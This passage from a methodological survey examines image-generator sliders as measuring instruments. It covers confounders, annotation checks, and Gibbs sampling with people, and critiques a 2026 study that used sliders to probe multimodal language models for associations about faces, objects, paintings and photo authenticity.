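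The midpoint of 0.5 is halfway between two text vectors, so a boundary near it is no more correct than one further away. The comparison between people and classifiers doesn't depend on that midpoint, because both judged the same images. For the same reason, uneven steps along the scale can't create a gap between the two, though they can change its size.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers failed to recognize generated animals in general. On 120 images made from the unmixed prompts, seven classifiers made no errors and AlexNet made one. This rules out a general failure, but it is weak evidence about the mixed images. The researchers leave open whether the gap comes from how the classifiers were trained or from the generated images themselves.

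The second possibility matters for any claim about categories. Suppose that, as α rises, Stable Diffusion adds fur to the animal before it adds long ears. A classifier that relies on texture would then label the image "rabbit" at a lower α than a person who looks at shape. If a generator changed the ears first, the order might reverse. Both gaps would be real for the images used, but neither would be a general difference in where people and classifiers place the boundary between ducks and rabbits.

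### Checks for a slider experiment

The first check is to have people annotate every image without knowing its slider value. Hareli and David found the age difference only because they asked about age, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found the earrings too late because they had not asked about jewelry. A fixed list of questions will always miss something, so the researcher should also show some annotators pairs of images from the same sequence and ask them to describe every difference. The researcher should do this on a small sample first and add the differences they report to the full list.

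Each image needs more than one rating. In Hareli and David's studies, the average rating of the intended emotion had a reliability of 0.55 with about 8 raters per image and 0.63 with about 15, where 1 would be perfect. The images were all meant to score high on that emotion, which lowers the reliability because there is little real difference between them for raters to agree on. An automatic annotator takes less work, but it should not be the system being probed or share that system's image encoder.

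With the annotations, the researcher can adjust for off-target change. For each sequence i, let ΔRᵢ be the change in the response and ΔOᵢₖ the change in off-target attribute k, and fit

ΔRᵢ = a + Σₖ bₖ · ΔOᵢₖ + errorᵢ

If age changes by about the same amount in every sequence, a estimates the effect of that change alone. In the invented example, the fit gives b = 0.30 for gender and a = 0, so the false age effect disappears.

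The adjustment depends on accurate labels. Suppose the annotators notice only half of the gender changes. They then label 95 percent of the sequences as unchanged, but about one in nineteen of these contains a change they missed. The estimate of a becomes 0.30 / 19, or about 0.016, so half of the false effect remains. The researcher should also leave out from the adjustment any attribute that is part of the target, such as wrinkles in a study of age.

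Annotation can't correct for an unintended change that nobody notices, but training several sliders for the same attribute may reveal it. Suppose one age slider adds earrings and another doesn't, and the classifier responds to earrings. The two sliders will then have different effects on the classifier's output, even when they age the faces by the same number of years. The researcher can conclude that age alone doesn't explain both results, even without knowing what caused the difference.

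Agreement between age sliders is informative only if they were likely to make different mistakes, so retraining with the same prompts on the same base model is a weak test. A stronger test would use one slider trained from prompts, another trained from image pairs and a third trained on a different base model. The researcher should compare them at settings that produce the same measured change in age, since the same slider value can produce very different amounts of aging.

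Several seeds and prompts are necessary because off-target changes often affect only some images. In the invented example, an experimenter who uses a single seed has a 90 percent chance of finding no effect and a 10 percent chance of finding one of 0.30. Even with ten seeds, there is a 35 percent chance that no face changes gender. Collecting more responses to the same images doesn't solve this. Hareli and David's first study had 606 participants but only four faces for each combination of gender, weight and emotion, so one unusually old-looking face could noticeably shift a group's average. Hu and colleagues simulated 19 participants for each classifier, but all of them judged the same 300 images, so the spread between them doesn't show how the boundary would move with new seeds.

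The margin of error should reflect the variation between sequences and between prompts, as well as the number of responses. The researcher should also repeat part of the experiment at another guidance setting. AlexNet's boundary moved from 0.362 to 0.464 as guidance rose from 2.5 to 15, a larger shift than the gap between people and most of the classifiers at any one setting.

The last check is to compare the results with real photographs. For the portrait experiment, the researcher could collect photographs of people of known age, measure how the classifier's score changes with age and compare this with the slider results. If the score falls with age only in the generated portraits, the classifier may be responding to the way one generator draws old skin. Studies with people should include photographs too. Hareli and David told participants that their image came from a mixture of real and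 generated pictures, but every image was generated. The ratings show that people were unsure whether the images were real, but without ratings of real photographs they don't establish that people can't tell the two kinds apart.

Photographs also have confounders, such as the short hair of some women in the parliamentary portraits, so a researcher can't tell from a disagreement alone whether the photographs or the generated faces gave the wrong result. The researcher can test each explanation separately. If hair length caused the gap between light and dark skin in the photographs, the gap should shrink when only women with similar hair are compared. If earrings hid the gap in the generated faces, it should appear when the earrings are removed.

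## Probing multimodal language models with sliders

In the portrait experiment, the researcher sets the slider and records a classifier's score. In their August 2026 study, Cherep and colleagues instead let the probed model's choices move ten sliders. They gave a multimodal language model a word, such as "intelligent", and a long series of choices between two generated faces, and recorded the sliders' positions. If the eyeglasses slider spent most of a run at high values, they concluded that the model associates glasses with intelligence. This is the most direct use of sliders as measuring instruments so far, and the method comes from experiments on people.

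### Gibbs sampling with people

Suppose a psychologist wants to know what people think a serious face looks like. Ten adjustable features with five settings each give nearly ten million faces, far too many to rate. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) had participants search for the face instead. Each participant sees a face with a slider for one feature and moves it until the face looks as serious as possible. The next participant starts from that face and gets a slider for the next feature. This procedure of changing one feature while the rest stay fixed is called Gibbs sampling, and the sequence of faces it produces is called a chain.

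To interpret a chain, Harrison and colleagues assume that each slider position i has a score ℓᵢ for how well the face fits the word, that random noise disturbs each score, and that people pick the position with the highest result. With a standard form of noise, this gives

P(choose position i) = e^(γℓᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(γℓⱼ)

where γ measures how consistently people choose. A long chain then visits each face z in proportion to e^(γℓ(z)), so faces that fit the word better appear more often. If γ is very large, the chain settles on a single face. If it is small, the chain wanders, and the visited faces show how much variation people accept.

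The derivation also assumes that the noise at one slider position is unrelated to the noise at the next, and that participants consider every position. Harrison and colleagues doubt that either assumption holds exactly but expect the consequences to be small.

Their face study used StyleGAN with ten directions found by principal component analysis, and six adjectives, including "trustworthy" and "youthful". They ran three chains of 50 steps per adjective with 293 participants, averaging five people's answers at each step. When other people rated the faces, most of the improvement in ratings came in the first ten steps, which made one pass through the ten directions. "Trustworthy" was the hardest adjective to capture.

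### From people to models

In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) tried the procedure on GPT-4 with colors written as three numbers. They left one number blank and asked the model to fill it in so that the color matched a word such as "strawberry". In another version, GPT-4 chose between two complete colors. These choices came closest to people's colors for four of the six words, but the distance was still between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Some of that distance probably comes from spreading 500 samples over 1,800 color bins.

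A model can fill in a blank with a number because it doesn't need to see the result, but it can't interpret a slider value of 0.7 until someone generates the picture. When Cherep and colleagues let models operate a slider directly, the models moved it back and forth, tested the ends and took tiny steps, and every move required another image. The researchers therefore still varied one slider at a time, but had the models choose between two pictures instead of moving the slider themselves.

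### One round with two sliders

This example uses the word "trustworthy" and two sliders, smiling and eyeglasses, which both run from 0 to 1. The chain is at (0.30, 0.60), which corresponds to a slight smile and fairly visible glasses.

1. The program draws a random new value for smiling, say 0.80. It generates the faces at (0.30, 0.60) and (0.80, 0.60), puts them in random order and asks the model which better matches "trustworthy". The model picks the broader smile, so the chain moves to (0.80, 0.60).
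2. The program draws a new value for eyeglasses, say 0.10, and shows the faces at (0.80, 0.60) and (0.80, 0.10). The model picks the face with glasses, so the chain stays at (0.80, 0.60) and records that setting again.

The next round then begins with the smiling slider. After many rounds, the recorded values for each slider form a distribution, which Cherep and colleagues summarize by its median. A median of 0.5 means no overall preference for high or low values.

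The recorded settings reveal preferences because a chain stays longer at images the model favors. Suppose the model picks face A over face B 75 percent of the time. Given the same number of proposals, the chain moves from B to A three times as readily as from A to B. In the long run, the moves in the two directions must balance, so the chain spends three times as long at A. In general,

P(model picks z′ over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ℓ(z′) − ℓ(z))))

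gives a chain that visits setting z in proportion to e^(ℓ(z)), where ℓ again scores how well the image fits the word.

This formula also gives the medians a rough meaning. If ℓ rises linearly along the smiling slider, a median of 0.62 means that the model picks the face at 1 over the face at 0 in 73 percent of comparisons, and a median of 0.85 means that it does so in 99 percent.

For the method to work, several things must hold:

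- Each choice must depend on a difference in a single score. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such score. Cherep and colleagues need the rule to hold only for pairs that differ on one slider, which is easier to satisfy than a rule for all pairs.
- The model must sometimes pick the worse image, and do so less often as the difference grows. If it always picked the face with even a slightly broader smile, the chain would climb to 1 and stay there, and a trivial preference would look like an overwhelming one.
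- The choice must not depend on which image comes first. Random ordering turns a habit of choosing the first image into a coin flip, which prevents a false preference but pulls the median toward 0.5.
- The chain must run long enough to forget its starting point.

The need for some randomness makes models harder to compare. Gemini 3 Flash produced the most extreme medians in the study, which could mean that it has stronger associations or that it answers more consistently. The medians describe choices between pairs of pictures, not how much glasses would matter if the model were screening job applicants.

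### The instrument

For each kind of image, Cherep and colleagues trained 64 rank-1 sliders on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX that needs four denoising steps. These are the *SliderSpace* sliders described earlier. A person kept ten of the 64, and their names came from automatic labeling.

The training prompts for faces were deliberately varied to cover four age groups, eight ethnic groups, different expressions and hairstyles, and details such as hearing aids and tattoos. During the experiment, the prompt stayed fixed so that differences between images would come mainly from the sliders.

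| Domain | Prompt, in brief | Target words |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | An ID photo of a person on a white background | attractive, criminal, fun, hardworking, intelligent, serious, trustworthy, youthful |
| Affordances (what one can do with an object, and how it feels or sounds) | A decorative colored object on a gray backdrop | sittable, carryable, throwable, breakable, bounceable, resonant, rough, squeezable |
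| Aesthetics | A painting | amateur, beautiful, cheap, expensive, experimental |
| Authenticity | A photograph of an outdoor city scene | authentic, manipulated |

They probed Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 235B. Each model completed ten chains of 2,000 choices for each of the 23 words, making 1.84 million choices across the four models.

In a test of the sampler without the sliders, Qwen3-VL chose between flat color tiles for eight words, such as "lemon" and "lavender". The chains settled on a sensible color for every word. This is good evidence that the choice procedure works, but three numbers directly set each tile's color, so the test can't reveal a fault in the image generator or its sliders.

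### What the models chose

The clearest results concern glasses and smiles. The table gives the median slider value for some of the face words.

| Word | Slider | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | Eyeglasses | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hardworking | Eyeglasses | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Fun | Smiling | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
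| Trustworthy | Smiling | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Trustworthy | Feminine | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Trustworthy | Eyeglasses | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Criminal | Masculine/Receding Hairline | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Criminal | Feminine | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Attractive | East Asian | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Cherep and colleagues name smiling as the top slider for "trustworthy", but its average of 0.65 is barely higher than the 0.63 for the "Feminine" slider. Glasses made a face less trustworthy for Claude and GPT-5.4 but more trustworthy for the other two models.

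The most troubling pattern is that all four models had medians below 0.5 on the "East Asian" slider for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". The medians on this slider weren't low for every trait, since three of the four models had medians well above 0.5 for "youthful". Cherep and colleagues present these results as candidate biases for further study and don't test whether they affect any decision.

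The paper gives each median with an interval containing the middle half of the recorded values. This interval is not a margin of error, because for a model with no preference it would span 0.25 to 0.75 however long the chain ran. The paper does not estimate, for example, how much Claude's median of 0.41 for "criminal" on the feminine slider would change if the experiment were repeated.

"Authentic" and "manipulated" gave less tidy results:

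| Word | Slider | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | Black and White | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| | Crushed Blacks | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| | Upscaling Noise | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| | Blending Errors | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| | Natural Edit | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Authentic | Black and White | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
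| | Blending Errors | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| | Natural Edit | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The models tended to choose images with noise or lost shadow detail ("crushed blacks") as manipulated, and all four avoided black-and-white images when choosing authentic ones. No slider stood out for "authentic", as the top one was only 0.05 above the typical one. For "intelligent", the glasses slider was 0.33 above the typical one. Cherep and colleagues describe "manipulated" and "authentic" as roughly opposite. The black-and-white results fit that description, but the average medians for "Natural Edit" and "Blending Errors" are slightly above 0.5 for both words.

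FLUX generated every image in this test, so none was an authentic photograph. The medians show which generated city scenes look processed to a model, but not whether it can tell a real photograph from an altered one.

Cherep and colleagues also compared the chains with two simpler procedures. In one, the model rated images from 1 to 10 as a single slider moved and the other nine stayed fixed. In the other, it chose between two images from such a series. Both gave flatter distributions than the chains. Their results differed more from the chains' results where slider values in the chains were more strongly correlated with each other (rank correlation 0.63).

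Some disagreement is expected because the simpler procedures set the other nine sliders at random, while the chain sets them by the model's earlier choices. For "intelligent", all four models had medians between 0.30 and 0.36 on the "Child" slider, so the chain mostly tested glasses on faces with low "Child" values. If glasses make adults look intelligent but have little effect on children, the chain will show a stronger preference for glasses. Neither distribution is wrong, and Cherep and colleagues caution that a more concentrated one isn't necessarily more accurate. They conclude that the chains expose biases that direct prompting hides, but both comparisons relied on images, and they did not ask the models in words whether glasses suggest intelligence.

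### The reachable range

A chain can only visit images that its ten sliders can produce. To test this range, Cherep and colleagues replaced the adjectives with ten descriptions of people, such as "woman" and "middle eastern person". For each description, Qwen3-VL made 1,000 choices in one chain, and Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the resulting faces matched it.

For eight descriptions, Gemini classified every face it checked as a match. It classified only 20 percent of the faces for "hispanic person" as matches, and none of those for "elderly person". The sliders never produced an old face, even though the training prompts included an elderly man and an elderly woman from each of the eight ethnic groups, so they could not have been used for the portrait experiment. Cherep and colleagues suggest that FLUX could produce the missing faces but that ten sliders are too few to steer it to them.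 More sliders would help, but they judged that this would take too many resources at this scale.

The chain contains no old faces, so none will appear in the result whether or not the model associates "trustworthy" with old people. A group's absence from the recorded faces is therefore not evidence that the model doesn't connect that group with the word.

When no slider controls an attribute directly, the model's association with that attribute can also be mistaken for an association with another. Suppose a model associates intelligence with age, and the eyeglasses slider makes faces look five years older as well as adding glasses. The chain would raise the eyeglasses slider because the resulting faces look older, and the researcher would report an association with glasses.

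The test ran only one chain per description, so a failure could mean that the sliders can't reach the target or that this chain didn't find it. "Hispanic" is also hard to judge from a face, so the low score may partly reflect Gemini's uncertainty. The eight successes are more convincing, because two different models had to recognize the same description. They show that some combination of sliders can produce a Black person, for example, but not that the chain reaches Black faces as easily as white ones. Cherep and colleagues expect groups that are common in FLUX's training data to be easier to reach.

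### Side effects and names

The paper validates single sliders much less thoroughly. For each slider, it shows a series of images in which that slider's value rises while the others stay fixed, and Cherep and colleagues describe the changes as coherent and monotone. They report no measurements of off-target change. They argue that each slider changes one thing because Gandikota and colleagues give the sliders orthogonal CLIP targets, but, as explained earlier, orthogonal targets don't guarantee this.

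The chain correctly records the slider settings the model selects, even when the sliders cause off-target changes. But all the study's conclusions about smiles, glasses or ethnicity depend on the slider names being accurate, which the paper doesn't test with people.

The runner-up labels give reasons for doubt. For the "East Asian" slider, the second- and third-best labels were "Bloodshot Eyes" and "Freckled Skin". If the slider reddens the eyes, that alone might make a face less attractive or trustworthy, and the study's most serious finding would then need another explanation. For the "Smiling" slider, the runners-up were East Asian and Southeast Asian ethnicity. The paper ranks these labels but doesn't give their scores, so a runner-up may have been far behind the top label.

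Some results also fit poorly with the sliders' names. Three of the four models had medians below 0.5 for "youthful" on the "Child" slider, and three of the four did for "rough" on the "Textured/Dusty" slider, where the best-scoring label was "Gray". The models may use these words in unexpected ways (people seldom call a child youthful), but a simpler explanation is that the sliders don't do quite what their names suggest. For the "Blending Errors" slider, which changes city scenes, the best-scoring label was "Hair Blending Errors".

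The glasses result looks more reliable. The runner-up labels for the glasses slider were types of facial hair, so the models might have been responding to beards. But the facial hair slider's medians for "intelligent" were only 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.74 to 0.85 for the glasses slider. If the facial hair slider does add beards, beards can't explain much of the preference.

The labeling also relied on Gemini models, the same family as one of the probed models. One matched labels to images, another refined the names, and Gemini 3 Flash, itself a probed model, judged the reachable range. If these models make the same errors, a wrong name could go undetected. Human raters would be a better check, and they could rate ten sliders in each of four domains fairly quickly.

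### The generator's own associations

If FLUX tends to draw glasses together with a collared shirt, the eyeglasses slider may add the collar too, and a model that associates intelligence with collars would then raise the slider. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on the generator, the sliders and the probed model together, but they don't measure how much each contributes.

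Harrison and colleagues did examine their generator. They had people describe the apparent age, gender, ethnicity, clothing, glasses and smiles in four sets of images:

- 300 photographs from StyleGAN's training data
- 300 faces from the full generator
- 300 faces in which only the ten directions varied
- 108 faces from the chains.

In the training photographs, men looked somewhat older than 30 on average and women slightly younger. The generator widened this gap before anyone made a choice.

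Harrison and colleagues explain how this can create a false association. If participants find younger faces more attractive and the generator's women look younger than its men, the chains for "attractive" will drift toward women even if participants have no preference between men and women. Men in the images were also more likely to wear glasses and formal clothes, which could push the chains for "intelligent" toward men. Harrison and colleagues recommend treating such results as exploratory and confirming them in experiments that don't use the generator.

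FLUX has its own associations, which are hard to guess. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested FLUX.1-dev, from the same family as the model that Cherep and colleagues used, on five hospital jobs. All of the generated nurses were women, as were 91 percent of the paramedics and 77 percent of the surgeons, but 73 percent of the cardiologists were men. The share of cardiologists who were men ranged from 43 to 96 percent when only the words for the type of portrait changed. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that Flux-1 generated mostly white people for both high- and low-income roles.

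In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), about 6 percent of the people FLUX drew in science and engineering jobs looked older than fifty, and none looked Asian. These figures come from ordinary prompts, so they don't show what happens when a slider moves. But if FLUX seldom draws East Asian faces unless asked, the ones it does draw may be less varied or less natural than its white faces, and the probed models could be reacting to that difference.

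Cherep and colleagues could test this by repeating the study of the four image sets with their own sliders. The most useful images would come from random slider settings, before any model has made a choice. If faces with high values on the "East Asian" slider also look older, less sharp or more tired to human raters, those differences could instead explain the low medians for "attractive".

Another approach starts from real photographs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a test in which a model compares two edited versions of the same photograph. The model chooses which person seems likely to be more educated, or which it would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. The edits are limited to the face, so the clothes and background should stay the same. An image editor still draws the new faces, so its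 associations can affect them. The method also requires researchers to decide in advance which faces to compare, whereas a chain can find a combination that nobody thought to test.

### Agreement across chains and models

Cherep and colleagues thoroughly tested whether the chains agreed. Their main measure, R̂, compares the spread of slider values across all the chains with the spread within a typical chain. It is 1 if the chains all cover the same values, and Zhu, Yan and Griffiths treated 1.1 or less as satisfactory. At 1.1, differences between chains account for about 17 percent of the total variance, and at 1.5 for about 56 percent. Each combination of word and slider has its own R̂ value, and each cell in the table gives the share of these values above 1.1, then the share above 1.5.

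| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 62% / 1% | 49% / 0% | 90% / 32% | 81% / 22% |
| Affordances | 5% / 0% | 16% / 1% | 61% / 10% | 61% / 12% |
| Aesthetics | 16% / 0% | 14% / 0% | 100% / 58% | 94% / 50% |
| Authenticity | 15% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 85% / 40% | 35% / 0% |

The demographic findings come from faces, where about half or more of each model's values exceed the usual limit. The problem is worst for Gemini 3 Flash, which also produced the most extreme medians, including 0.87 for "criminal" on the masculine slider and 0.16 for "attractive" on the East Asian one. Those two medians warrant particular caution.

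One cause is that the chains moved too little. Each slider received 200 proposals per chain, and Gemini typically accepted 15 percent of them for faces and 7 percent for paintings. A chain therefore visited only about 30 different values of a face slider, or 14 of a painting slider. Cherep and colleagues tried proposing values close to the current one, but this made agreement worse.

Longer chains might not solve the problem, because each chain had its own seed and so its own underlying face. Glasses might make one face look intelligent and another look older. Each chain would then settle on a different distribution, and R̂ would stay above 1 however long they ran. Running several chains from each seed would help distinguish this explanation from chains that were too short. If chains with the same seed agree and those with different seeds don't, the association depends on the face. The paper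 doesn't report such a test.

Agreement between models was moderate. Cherep and colleagues ranked each model's slider values and correlated the rankings for each pair of models. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.69 for authenticity, from 0.30 to 0.56 for faces and affordances, and from 0.07 to 0.30 for aesthetics. The researchers suggest that models agree more when a concept has a sharp visual signature, as an edited photograph does. The authenticity correlations are quite uncertain, though, because each is based on only 20 values (two words and ten sliders).

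A simpler check is whether the four models' face medians fall on the same side of 0.5. They do in more than 30 of the 80 combinations of face word and slider. If each model's direction were a coin flip, this would happen in about 10, so the models are clearly responding to something in common.

The four models may agree because of something in the pictures. Cherep and colleagues used only one generator and one set of sliders per domain, so all four models chose among images made the same way. If the East Asian slider also reddens the eyes, it does so for every model, and agreement between the models can't rule out such a fault in the generator or sliders.

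They also ran no chains with people, although they point out that people could use the same sliders as the models and that the results would be directly comparable. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether the models' associations are stronger than, weaker than or the same as people's. Harrison and colleagues found that people, too, tended to see intelligence in faces with glasses.
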